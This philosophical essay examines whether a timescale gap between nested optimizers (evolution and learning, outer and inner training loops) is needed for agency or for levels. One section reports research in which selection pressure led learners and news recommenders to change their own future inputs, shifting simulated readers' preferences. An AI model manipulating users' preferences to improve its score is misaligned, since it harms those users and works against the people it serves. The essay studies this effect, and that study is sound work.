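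Orseau and colleagues' test and the causal test give different answers about whether some inner levels are agents. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a policy network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that "it wants to win" describes the network far more simply than a list of its weights. The frozen network isn't an agent by the causal test, because it would keep playing for the old goal if the rules changed so that the loser won.

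Kenton and colleagues object that a test based only on actual behaviour may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. The causal test avoids this mistake, but it requires interventions that nobody could carry out on most of evolutionary history. Neither test uses the speed of a process as evidence of agency.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the good ones. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, so every action matters. Demski classifies natural selection as a selection process, and thermostats and plants as controllers.

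Selection often produces controllers, as when evolution produces a wasp that steers towards hosts. In such cases, the slow outer level selects and the fast inner level acts. A chess program reverses the speeds, since it examines many moves internally before making one in the game. Its selecting level is the faster one, so a process doesn't have to be slow to be selective.

Demski thinks a controller that searches internally is clearly agent-like, but suspects that agency begins with something simpler. A selection process can also become more like a controller. Some search algorithms build a model of which options are likely to score well, and could use it to plan their next trial. An outer loop of this kind would be a better candidate for agency than natural selection, which has no such model, even if both were equally slow.

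The distinction between selection and control isn't exact. Demski considers defining selection as a process in which only the end result matters, but evolution doesn't fit this definition, because organisms have to survive along the way. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused. The distinction is therefore weak evidence that evolution is not an agent, though the chess program still shows that selecting and being slow are separate properties.

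### Okasha's requirement of unity

People often talk about evolution as an agent. Veit (2021) notes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that popular culture has "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) separates this way of talking from biologists' habit of treating an organism as if it had goals. As the philosopher Robert Wilson explains in a review of the book, "Type 1" agential thinking applies to the products of selection, such as a cactus that grows spines to protect itself, while "Type 2" applies to the process of selection. Okasha argues that Type 2 thinking often goes too far.

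One of Okasha's reasons is that no general theorem shows that natural selection maximizes fitness. It does so in some models, but only under restrictive assumptions, which fail for the declining group of cooperators. He concludes that biologists have to justify claims about adaptation with evidence about particular organisms.

Type 1 thinking specifically requires unity of purpose. An organism is agent-like only if its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria make the plant male-sterile. Plants usually inherit mitochondria through the seed, not the pollen, so these genes lose nothing when a plant makes no pollen, and they gain if it makes more seeds instead. Okasha treats male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes but not of the plant.

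Wilson objects that almost no organism is completely free of such conflicts, and that people remain agents despite considerable inner conflict. One could also say that the plant tolerates its mitochondria. If he is right, unity comes in degrees and can't determine exactly where agency stops. But unity would still depend on conflict rather than speed. The plant's mitochondrial and nuclear genes both pass to new plants once per generation, and their interests differ because they take different routes.

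Biologists also disagree about how literally to take talk of agents. *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner 2019), a reply to Okasha's book, defends the concept as useful in research. On that view, calling an organism an agent can be good science even if the organism has no mind.

### When a group counts as an adapted unit

Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, give the most precise account of when selection produces something like an agent at a higher level. They treat a group as if it were choosing its collective traits to maximize its expected reproductive success:

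$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi} W(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the group's traits, $\Pi$ is the set of traits it could have, and $W$ is its fitness. They then look for mathematical links between this imaginary choice and the way natural selection changes gene frequencies. One link is that no gene frequency is expected to change if every group already has the best possible traits.

They examine six links in three kinds of group:

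- In clonal groups, whose members are genetically identical, all six hold.
- In genetically mixed groups whose members all have the same expected reproductive success, four hold.
- In mixed groups whose members compete with one another, none holds.

The two failures in the middle case come from a coordination problem. A trait can harm a group if one member has it but help if all ten do. In a clonal group, every member has the trait or none does, so the trait spreads as soon as it appears. In a mixed group, a rare carrier is nearly always alone, so the trait disappears and the groups keep a worse one.

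The earlier example of cooperators and defectors shows the effect of conflict. The cooperators' overall share rose from 50% to 57% in one generation. It would have risen to 62% if the members of each group had divided its offspring equally, because there would have been no selection within groups. The length of a generation is the same in both cases.

Gardner and Grafen's model has one timescale. They calculate a group's success by averaging its members' offspring over one generation, so groups and individuals reproduce at the same pace in all three cases. The number of links still changes from six to zero. If their definition of adaptation is right, this is strong evidence that the conditions for group adaptation concern conflict and coordination.

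Gardner and Grafen accept that no real group is completely free of internal selection, but think the idea of group adaptation remains useful where such selection is negligible. In honeybee colonies, for instance, workers police one another's reproduction. This policing is a cause of group adaptation, not an example of it, because it has to exist before selection can act on the colony as a unit. Worker sterility isn't a reliable sign of unity, since even sterile workers can come into conflict over the colony's sex ratio.

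The later paper *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* argues that the links can be understood in two ways, with different implications, so the count of six, four and zero may not be final. The original model left out class structure, meaning lasting differences in role such as those between queens and workers. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, develop a theory for species that always live in colonies with such a division of labour.

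### Inner learners of a different kind

An inner loop can differ from its outer loop in important ways besides speed. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019), an early study of meta-learning, found such differences by comparing ordinary networks, which learn slowly through gradient descent, with networks that an outer loop had trained to learn quickly.

One task was to learn an unknown rule $y=Wx$ from examples. Any matrix $W$ is a sum of separate patterns of different strengths. An ordinary network learns the strongest pattern first, and the time it takes to learn each pattern is inversely proportional to that pattern's strength. The meta-trained networks were given a new $W$ in each episode and learned almost all of its patterns at once, as an ideal statistical method would. Rabinowitz found the same contrast in a nonlinear version of the task and in a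 task where the right action depended on the context.

Speeding up the ordinary networks would not have removed this difference. Gradient descent, the usual outer loop, can therefore build an inner loop that learns differently, and we can't infer the agency of one from that of the other.

In the task of learning $W$, the inner loop would fail the causal test. At each step, the meta-trained network receives a new $x$ and the previous correct $y$, but not its score. If the researchers began to reward answers twice as large as $y$, the network would keep predicting $y$ until further training by the outer loop changed its weights. The network that chooses between two levers can adapt without any change to its weights, because it receives the reward as an input. Both systems have a fast inner loop and a slow outer one, but only the lever network's inner loop adapts when the consequences of its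 actions change.

### A gap, selection and one more condition

The best reply in defense of the claim that a timescale gap is enough accepts that a gap and selection need a further condition. Gardner and Grafen's results suggest that selection within the selected units must be negligible. The gap would then give the fast process time to produce its results, selection would act on those results, and the absence of internal conflict would keep the retained changes directed at one goal.

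The microbe experiments fit this reply fairly well. In the bacterial mats, both treatments had a timescale gap and selection, but traits that helped the group did worse when lineages mixed, so a gap and selection can't have been enough. Snowflake-yeast clusters are nearly clonal, and evolved to be larger under daily selection for fast sinking. If the researchers switched to favouring slow sinking, the clusters would probably evolve to be smaller, which would satisfy the causal test.

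With the extra condition, slow selection can be enough to produce an adapted unit. That unit is the cluster or its lineage, not the daily round of selection that shaped it. The extra condition also separates the successful cases from the failures without reference to rates. The agency in the yeast is weak, since a single cluster would not respond if the researchers reversed the selection rule, although its descendants would after many more rounds of selection.

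## Whether an agentic level needs a timescale gap

A timescale gap could be necessary for a level to be agentic, even though it isn't sufficient. If it is necessary, a system can steer towards a goal only if it adapts much faster than the process that shapes it. The best argument for this comes from biologists who study when learning has a net benefit.

### When learning pays

Plotkin and Odling-Smee (1981), in *A multiple-level model of evolution and its implications for sociobiology*, argued that selection on genes can't by itself account for complex learned social behaviour. In their model, genetic evolution has produced further levels that connect genes to such behaviour: development, individual learning and culture. Learning is a useful addition only if it can do something that genes can't, and the usual explanation is that it can keep up with faster changes. According to Bergman and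 Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, the biologist David Stephens concluded in 1991 that learning is advantageous when events change between generations but are regular within a generation.

The wasps show how this depends on a timescale gap. A female learns a colour within a day. Suppose an inborn preference for one colour would take about 140 days to evolve, as better learning did. If the colour of the surfaces where hosts live changed every hour, what a wasp learned would be out of date before she could use it. If the colour stayed yellow for years, daughters that preferred yellow from birth would do just as well without spending time on learning. Learning is therefore worthwhile when a colour typically lasts for more than a day and less than about 140 days. If learning were as slow as evolution, there would be no such range, and learning would never be worthwhile.

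In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) tested part of this argument in simulated populations of 1,000 foragers. Each forager had a network of ten nodes that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as its colour. Evolution could change every connection, but learning could change only the four that led to the output. In most runs a forager lived for 500 time steps, and it couldn't eat during the steps it spent learning. The best cue shifted every 1, 10 or 100 generations.

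Learning evolved readily, but less often in nearly constant environments or among short-lived foragers. Where it evolved, the frequency and size of environmental changes had surprisingly little effect on how long or how fast the foragers learned. *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* reports a similar pattern for two kinds of individual learning. Kozielska and Weissing kept the environment constant within each lifetime, so their results support only the upper end of the range. For the lower end, *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* cites models in which very rapid change selects against learning from others, because the information is already outdated.

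The roles of learning and evolution also shift as the environment changes faster. According to *How learning can change the course of evolution*, when changes come faster than evolution can follow, learning handles them and natural selection makes learning more efficient. If the environment then stops changing, an ability that once took much learning can become inborn. But *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* notes that this may never happen if the drawbacks of learning are small enough. A learner can therefore persist even where evolution has enough time to make learning unnecessary.

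### Networks that learn not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, give the most exact version of the argument. In their model, an agent with a lifetime of $T$ steps chooses between two levers at each step. The safe lever always pays 0. The risky lever has an average payoff $\mu$ that stays the same within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$. Each pull of the risky lever also adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_l$.

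The spread $\sigma_p$ represents ecological uncertainty, meaning how much the world differs from one lifetime to the next. The noise $\sigma_l$ represents task complexity, because more noise means that an agent needs more pulls to find out which lever is better. The agent can pull the risky lever $n$ times, form an estimate $\hat\mu_n$ of its average payoff, and then keep to the lever that looks better. Its expected total is

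$$R(n)=-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\,\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu_n>0)\big]$$

The first term is the cost of exploring, since each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The second is the payoff from the rest of the lifetime, where $\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu_n>0)$ is 1 if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. An agent that never explores gets a total of 0, so exploring is worthwhile only if $R(n)$ is positive for some $n$. The formula gives these minimum lifetimes:

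| Uncertainty $\sigma_p$ | Noise $\sigma_l$ | Chance that the risky lever is better | Shortest lifetime in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 31% | 5 pulls |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 41 pulls |
| 1 | 3 | 16% | about 370 pulls |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% | about 7,800 pulls |

An agent can do best by not learning, even when the knowledge would be valuable. In the third row, an agent with a lifetime of 100 pulls would gain about 8 on average if it knew from the start which lever was better. But it would lose more than that by finding out, so its best policy is to always choose the safe lever.

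Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on this task. An outer loop of gradient descent adjusted the weights between lifetimes. Within a lifetime, the weights stayed fixed, but the network's internal state could respond to its last action, its last reward and a clock. The networks behaved much as the formula predicts. Some explored and then chose the better lever, while others took the safe lever regardless of the reward the risky one would have given. Longer lifetimes made learning worthwhile under more combinations of uncertainty and noise.

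The change between the two behaviours was abrupt. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting points near the boundary, where learning was only slightly better than not learning. Some never touched the risky lever, while the rest explored. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted a similar strategy.

A second experiment used a small maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of eleven. Each time the network reached a reward, it went back to the start. Networks trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the smallest reward every time. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward and, with still longer lifetimes, for the largest. When too little time remained to reach the reward they had been collecting, the networks that searched switched to the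 smallest one, which was nearby. But networks did worse when their lifetime was shorter or longer than the one they had trained with.

### Learning agents and other agents

These experiments support the idea that learning can arise only if a lifetime is long enough to use what the learner finds out. A longer lifetime also means more inner steps per outer-loop evaluation, so a wider timescale gap favours learning. But the gap doesn't determine the result. With lifetimes of 100 pulls and $\sigma_p=1$, exploring is no longer the best policy when the noise rises from 1 to 3, although both loops run at the same speeds as before.

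They also leave open whether something that doesn't learn can be an agent. *Born to Learn* (2017) asks whether intelligent systems need to learn or could be "born already knowing". The network that always walks to the smallest reward is an unclear case because the reward never moves, so "follow this route" describes its behaviour about as well as "get that reward".

A navigation program is a clearer example. Suppose its code never changes and it keeps no record of past journeys. It reads a map that includes current road closures and returns the shortest open route. If a bridge closes, the program picks another way to the same destination. It qualifies as an agent by the causal test, as long as the map shows what has changed. It doesn't adapt over time, so it has no rate of learning to compare with that of a slower process.

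A defender of the timescale view could reply that the program does contain a gap, because it searches through routes in milliseconds and the journey takes an hour. But a programmer could replace the search with a table that gives the same routes under the same closures. If 20 roads might close, the table would need about a million entries for each pair of starting point and destination. The strict definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* would not count the table as an optimizer because it doesn't search, but that definition doesn't require a search to run at any particular speed.

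Compiling the table of routes would take far longer than a journey. Agents may well need a slow process to produce them, as organisms needed evolution. But this concerns how agents arise, and an exact copy of the table would give the same routes whatever its history.

### Two learners at the same speed

Rates matter even less when two agents exist side by side. Suppose two neighbouring animals keep meeting over food worth 2. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets all of it. If both yield, they get 1 each, and if both fight, injuries leave each with −1 on average. Biologists call this the hawk–dove game. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two animals' chances of fighting. When the other animal fights with probability $q$, fighting beats yielding by $1-2q$. If each animal adjusts its own chance of fighting in proportion to this advantage, at the same rate $k$, then

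$$\frac{dp}{dt}=k(1-2q),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=k(1-2p)$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $d(p-q)/dt=2k(p-q)$, so any difference between the animals grows. If they start at 0.55 and 0.45 with $k=0.1$, then after about 11.5 time units one always fights and the other always yields.

The animals learn equally fast, but they are still two agents. Each responds to the consequences of its own behaviour, so both would learn to fight if fighting stopped causing injuries. A timescale gap between them would not strengthen the case for calling either one an agent.

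The lack of a gap does make their behaviour harder to predict. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* criticizes the biologist Harley's earlier analysis of such games for treating the other learners as a fixed, averaged environment. That shortcut would be reasonable if the others changed much more slowly. Here the average opponent fights half the time, so under the shortcut neither animal would have reason to change, and the analysis would miss the split into a fighter and a yielder.

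Kuchling and colleagues argue that several timescales emerge when sufficiently complex systems evolve in response to one another, as predators and prey do. If they are right, some timescale gaps result from interaction between adaptive systems, so those gaps can't have been a precondition for it.

A timescale gap can therefore matter, if at all, only where one level shapes another. Even there, the proofs for equal step sizes show that two nested processes can keep their separate roles without a gap. Likewise, rotifers still look for food when algae evolve within a single population cycle.

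### An outer loop that made short-sighted learners look ahead

An experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how strongly one level can influence another when both act equally often. The researchers were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which are meant to predict what people will click. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict. The researchers called the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. An incentive to cause this shift is "hidden" if the shift would improve the algorithm's score but the algorithm wouldn't learn to cause it.

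Their main test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1, so constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0. Each learner had one adjustable number, which set its chance of defecting, and its learning rule counted only the immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues wanted it to defect, as a learner not optimizing for its future inputs would. On its own, it almost always learned to defect.

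They then added an outer loop, population-based training, with 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. After every $T$ steps, it ranked the learners only by their reward on the last step, replaced the bottom 20% with copies from the top 20%, and then randomly altered the learning rates. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated more than they defected, although neither loop gave any explicit credit for later rewards.

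Suppose five learners all cooperate, each in its own copy of the game, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 on that step, and the outer loop copies it. From the next step on, it earns −0.5, because its game now contains an earlier defection, while the cooperators still earn 0. Its copy's reward drops in the same way one step later. The outer loop soon replaces the original defector with a copy of a better performer. Repeated selection on present rewards therefore favours learners whose past moves left them in a good position.

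This happened even when $T$ was 1, so that the inner and outer loops both acted at every step. This is good evidence that an outer loop can reshape an inner one without updating less often. The outer loop's influence still builds up over many steps, because copies keep what earlier selection favoured, so its effective rate may be slower than its update frequency.

The kind of outer loop also mattered. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the last $T$ steps, cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. With $T=1$, that total is just the immediate reward, so both loops optimized the same thing.

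A further control removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time, even though it too counted only immediate rewards. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so cooperation can look better than it is. These runs needed specially chosen starting conditions, but they show that apparently far-sighted behaviour can come from a misleading correlation.

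Krueger and colleagues largely prevented the effect by moving learners between copies of the game after each step, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without an outer loop, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in a simpler prediction task, though with only 10 learners and $T=1$, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

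The paper also simulates a news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, with selection on accuracy every 10 steps. Selection made them accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and concentrated the audience more quickly on a single type of reader. Compared with equally accurate recommenders that weren't under selection, those under selection changed readers more when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Moving the recommenders between sites didn't help here.

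The simulation assumed that articles change readers' interests, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real site. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the original tests. Later research has mostly been about how recommenders that plan ahead affect their users. These recommenders don't need an outer loop to make them far-sighted. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that such systems can develop long-term policies that influence users' preferences and beliefs, and that somebody could deliberately build one to do this.

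*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares recommenders trained with and without a penalty for shifting the preferences of simulated users. In one comparison, the recommender trained without the penalty scored 7.49 by users' final preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. These results support the worry about recommenders, but they don't test whether adding an outer loop causes the problem.

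The 2020 experiment also doesn't show that the outer loop had a goal. Population-based training applied one fixed rule, copying whatever scored well, and would have kept applying it regardless of the effects on readers. An "incentive" in Krueger and colleagues' sense is only a behaviour that would improve performance. Cooperation nearly disappeared when its benefits went to other learners, so the population and its outer loop together do respond to consequences. Kenton and colleagues might therefore count the combination as an agent, as they count a thermostat together with its designers. But each learner had only one adjustable number, which is too little to represent a plan for the future.

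### Do the boundaries between levels leak?

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the boundary around each level as a convenient but leaky abstraction. The outer level may fail to control the inner one because it is too slow to matter, has been changed by the inner level, or no longer exists. The main example is evolution, which can't correct a person's behaviour during their lifetime and might need hundreds of thousands of years to respond to a new way of life.

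The outer level's slowness is a good reason to doubt that it is in control, but does little to show that the boundary is leaky, because on the timescale view a wide gap is the reason for treating learning separately. Gwern mentions cancer as an exception, since cells then evolve inside one body. This crosses the usual line between a lifetime and evolution, but the evolving population is made up of cells rather than people.

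The inner level's power to change the outer one is a more serious problem for sharp boundaries. Learning can speed up or slow down genetic change, but that influence alone doesn't count as a leak, since singular perturbation theory already allows a fast process to affect a slow one. A leak in a stronger sense would occur if the inner process changed the rule used to evaluate it. Krueger and colleagues' learners changed their future inputs, but the rule for copying the learners stayed the same. Self-referential networks rewrite all their own weights, but the researchers still decided which networks to keep. People come closer when they use genetic tests to choose embryos, since learned knowledge then helps determine which genes spread.

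The case most relevant to whether a gap is necessary is one in which the outer level has disappeared. Gwern imagines self-copying machines with such good error correction that they never vary. Every covariance in the Price equation would then be zero, so selection could change nothing, however long the machines kept copying themselves. They would still keep any ability they already had to find raw materials and avoid obstacles.

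A language model that is no longer being trained is a less exotic example. It has no ongoing outer process whose speed we could compare with that of its adaptation to context, but it keeps whatever ability it had to revise its plans.

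## Whether the boundary is a matter of degree or of convention

People who doubt that levels are sharp often run three claims together:

- The boundary is vague, meaning that some cases are borderline. Nobody can name the exact ratio of rates at which one process becomes two.
- The boundary is relative, meaning that its position depends on something an observer has to specify, such as a period of time.
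- The boundary is conventional, meaning that two observers could agree on all the facts, specify the same things, and still draw it differently without either being wrong.

A boundary can be vague, like the foot of a hill, relative to a place, like noon, or conventional, like starting the year on 1 January. Evidence that a boundary is one of these doesn't establish that it is either of the others. A hill doesn't need an exact edge to be a hill, and noon varies from place to place even though nobody chooses when the sun is highest over Lisbon.

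### A continuum of systems and a single system

The four-state chain changes smoothly as the links between its two pairs, A1–A2 and B1–B2, get stronger, so "has two levels" is vague. That vagueness doesn't make the division within the original chain arbitrary.

Suppose an observer groups A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 instead. If the chain starts in A1, then after five steps each group has a probability of almost exactly 50%, so the group totals no longer give any information about where the chain started. But within the first group, A1 still has more than 99% of the probability, and this imbalance takes about 500 steps to fade. The new groups mix quickly with each other and slowly within themselves, which is the reverse of what near-decomposability requires. The original grouping is better because of how the chain moves, regardless of what the observer prefers.

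*Levels of Organization in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a more general version of this idea from the philosopher William Wimsatt. If we plot how regular and predictable things are against their size, levels appear as peaks. Some peaks may be low or broad, so it can be vague which ones count as levels, but the observer doesn't decide where they are. Critics ask which regularities to include and how to count them, and different answers could move the peaks. Wimsatt's best defense is his further requirement that levels be robust, meaning that people can detect them in several independent ways.

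*Time Variable and Time Scales in Natural Systems and Their Modeling* distinguishes epistemic timescales, at which somebody observes or describes a system, from intrinsic ones, which don't depend on an observer. A biologist could estimate intrinsic timescales from how quickly a system recovers after a disturbance and from how long its spontaneous fluctuations last. If both methods give the same gap between timescales, the gap is unlikely to come from the method.

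### Counting updates and measuring rates

A poor measure can make levels appear where the dynamics have none. Suppose component A moves by 0.001 at every step, and component B moves by 1 every thousand steps. Their update frequencies differ by a factor of 1,000, but their effective rates are equal, because both move by 1 per thousand steps.

The difference hardly matters for a third component that follows one of them with a settling time of 100 steps. If it follows A, it lags by a constant 0.1. If it follows B, the lag is 1 just after each jump and shrinks to almost nothing before the next, but its average is also 0.1. Only a process sensitive to the jumps themselves would behave differently on average.

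The size and direction of the updates can reverse the order. If each update is equally likely to go up or down, then after a million steps A has typically moved about 1 from its starting point, while B, which updates far less often, has moved about 32. Nested Learning orders by update frequency, so it would rank A as faster than B in both cases.

Effective rates would be little better if they changed with the variables an observer used. Near a fixed point, where the system is at rest, they don't. Write the system as $dz/dt=F(z)$, where $z$ is the list of variables, and let $\delta$ be a small deviation from the fixed point. Then

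$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=J\delta$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at the fixed point. The eigenvalues of $J$ give the rates at which deviations grow or shrink. Now let an observer use new variables $w=h(z)$, where $h$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. If $H$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ at the fixed point, the deviation in the new variables is $\eta=H\delta$, so

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt}=HJH^{-1}\eta$$

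If $Jv=\lambda v$, then $HJH^{-1}(Hv)=\lambda(Hv)$, so $HJH^{-1}$ has the same eigenvalues as $J$. Measuring time in years instead of seconds multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same number, which also leaves their ratios unchanged.

The two-variable system from singular perturbation theory shows what this does and doesn't protect. At ε = 0.1, its rates are 8.87 and 1.13. An observer who tracks the sum $u=x+y$ and the difference $v=x-y$ gets different equations:

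$$\frac{du}{dt}=-0.5u-10.5v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=0.5u-9.5v$$

The rates are still 8.87 and 1.13, but neither $u$ nor $v$ is nearly free of the fast motion, as $y$ was in the original description. Choosing different variables doesn't change the number of modes or the ratio of their rates, but it can change whether any one variable counts as slow. Similarly, a trained model could have a real timescale gap that doesn't fall exactly between the variables engineers call weights and context.

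The guarantee also holds only near a fixed point. Evolving populations and unfinished training runs are often far from one, where the rates at any given moment can depend on the choice of variables. The guarantee doesn't cover an observer who leaves out a variable either, because nobody can recover the missing variable from the rest.

### What the observer still chooses

Even with a good measure of rates, an observer has to make three choices:

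- **The variables.** Somebody who records a wasp's choices over one afternoon, but not the state of her memory, may miss a slow process altogether.
- **The period.** Over five steps, the pairs in the chain look isolated from each other. Over several thousand steps, all four states look like one pool.
- **The tolerated error.** A reduced model is never exactly right unless the system is specially arranged, so somebody has to decide how wrong it may be.

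In the two-variable system, the effect of the tolerated error is easy to calculate. The reduced model predicts a slow rate of 1. If the true rate is $r$, then $\varepsilon=(r-1)/r^2$, which gives these limits:

| How far the true slow rate may exceed the prediction | Largest acceptable ε | Smallest acceptable value of 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0098 | 102 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 22 |
| 20% | 0.139 | 7.2 |

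Someone who accepts an error of 20% will find two usable levels where someone who accepts only 1% will not. They agree about the system, and each could work out the other's answer. Whatever error they accept, this system has no separate fast and slow modes once ε exceeds 0.25.

The boundary is relative to these choices, but it would be conventional only if there were no reason to prefer one choice over another. The purpose of the division usually provides a reason. For example, an engineer who needs a prediction accurate to 1% has a reason to reject a model that is wrong by 13%.

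### Causes that depend on the timescale

In *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger extends this point from rates to causes, arguing that even a simple claim that one thing causes another can rest on assumptions that hold only over a certain period.

His main example, from work by Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon, is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. In the short run, deeper water raises the pressure at the bottom, and the pressure and the size of the drain determine how fast water flows out. In the long run, the depth settles where outflow equals inflow, so only the tap determines the outflow.

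Suppose 10 litres per minute flow into the bath and a tenth of the water drains out each minute, so the bath settles at 100 litres. If the drain is then widened so that a fifth drains out each minute, the outflow jumps to 20 litres per minute, but it falls back towards 10 as the water falls towards 50 litres. After half an hour it is 10.02. The size of the drain therefore affects the outflow over one minute but hardly at all over an hour, and measuring the outflow would confirm both results.

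Weinberger takes two operations from Iwasaki and Simon that connect such descriptions. "Equilibration" treats a fast variable as already settled, which suits a longer timescale. "Exogenization" treats a slow or weak influence as absent, which suits a shorter one. A farmer who compares harvests over several years can treat rainfall as exogenous, meaning that nothing in the model affects it. Over a century, farming affects the climate, so the assumption fails.

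A wasp's genes affect what she learns in a day and are not changed by it, but over ten generations of selection for learning, how well wasps learn also affects which genes become common.

Weinberger argues that causal models are built from claims about which variables are independent and which are exogenous, so if those claims depend on the timescale, every causal model does too. This is his answer to the objection that only the models are relative, and that a complete instant-by-instant description of the bathtub would not be. He accepts that treating the bath as settled, or rain as unaffected by the harvest, is an idealization, because no real bath is perfectly settled and the harvest always has some tiny effect on rain. But the size of the resulting error is a fact about the bath or the climate. A causal description can therefore be relative to a timescale and still be objective, in the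 sense that people who fix the same timescale can test it and find it wrong.

### Scales instead of levels

Some philosophers would drop levels but keep timescales. Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, argues that everything useful in talk of levels comes from two clearer ideas, composition and scale. He finds that attempts to define when two things share a level tend to fail. Under a strict definition based on composition, identical sodium channels in a rod cell and a cone cell of the eye can't be on the same level, which is the same problem as with heart and liver cells. Under a looser definition, a channel in a rod is on the same level as a whole cone cell.

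Eronen also doubts that scientists rely on levels as much as philosophers suppose. He searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* and found the phrase "cellular level" in under 3.5% of papers. This is weak evidence, since scientists can rely on levels without using that phrase.

Eronen proposes placing things on scales of size or time. People can divide a scale into segments, such as the scale of cells, but he calls this "merely heuristic" because the scale is continuous. Things on a continuous scale may still form clusters, as the chain's settling times do. Eronen accepts that Wimsatt's peaks of regularity are compatible with his own account, so once the rates are known, much of the remaining dispute is over whether to call a cluster a level.

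Potochnik and McGill likewise say that scale is continuous, and that the boundaries of their "quasi levels" depend on the question. For example, a squirrel is about 0.1 metres tall and its tree about 10. Some trees produce most of their seeds in occasional large bursts, which limits how many the squirrels can eat. One squirrel eats too little to drive the evolution of this pattern, so a biologist studying the pattern has to relate a single tree to a whole population of squirrels. For a biologist studying how species move north as the climate warms, the difference in size hardly matters, because squirrels and trees spread over similar distances.

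Biologists choose the question here according to their interests, but that choice doesn't determine the answer. Choosing another boundary could not make one squirrel eat enough acorns. The same holds for a pair of bird species. Within 10 metres, more of one species means fewer of the other, because they compete for nesting sites. Over 10 kilometres, the two are common in the same places, because both prefer coniferous forest. These examples are good evidence that quasi levels are relative, but they count against the stronger claim that the levels are conventional.

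In the later *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik objects specifically to defining levels by rates. The rate of a process matters only relative to the rates of other processes in the same interacting system, so rates produce "nests" rather than levels that run across nature. This objection defeats any claim that learning in wasps and learning in crows occupy one universal level. But it does little to weaken the division of nested optimizers by timescale, because an outer loop always interacts with the inner loop it shapes.

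Potochnik also wonders how much quasi levels add to the observation that causes vary with scale. A measured gap does add something, because a modeller can use it to decide which variables to hold constant and to predict how large the resulting error will be. Where nobody has measured a gap, her doubt seems justified.

### Graded units of selection

The same questions arise about units of selection, without any reference to rates. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) uses several graded tests rather than a single one. Populations that undergo natural selection range from clear to marginal cases in more than one respect, such as how faithfully parents pass on their traits, so a population can be a clear case in one respect and marginal in another.

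Reproduction is also a matter of degree. Hundreds of seemingly separate aspen trees can grow from one root system, so producing another trunk is partly reproduction and partly growth. Groups of cells or animals range from temporary gatherings to sponges, which most biologists count as organisms. Partnerships between species vary too. A lichen can reproduce by releasing packets that contain both its fungus and its alga. Some gobies, which are small fish, share a burrow with a shrimp, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it is a stretch to say that the pair reproduces.

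These cases make the boundary vague, but biologists still can't put it wherever they like. Some biologists count all the plants descended asexually from one fertilized egg as a single individual, so a whole field of dandelions might be one individual. Godfrey-Smith replies that if reproduction required a genetically new individual, a bacterium that divided without mutating would only be growing. Yet bacteria that divide and compete clearly evolve by natural selection, so the genetic rule fails as a general definition, although the aspens remain a borderline case.

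*Bivalent Selection and Graded Darwinian Individuality* argues that a population can have a whole number of members, each either in it or not, even if the members are individuals to different degrees. For example, a biologist can count 40 groups of cells before deciding how organism-like each one is.

### Whether agency inherits the answer

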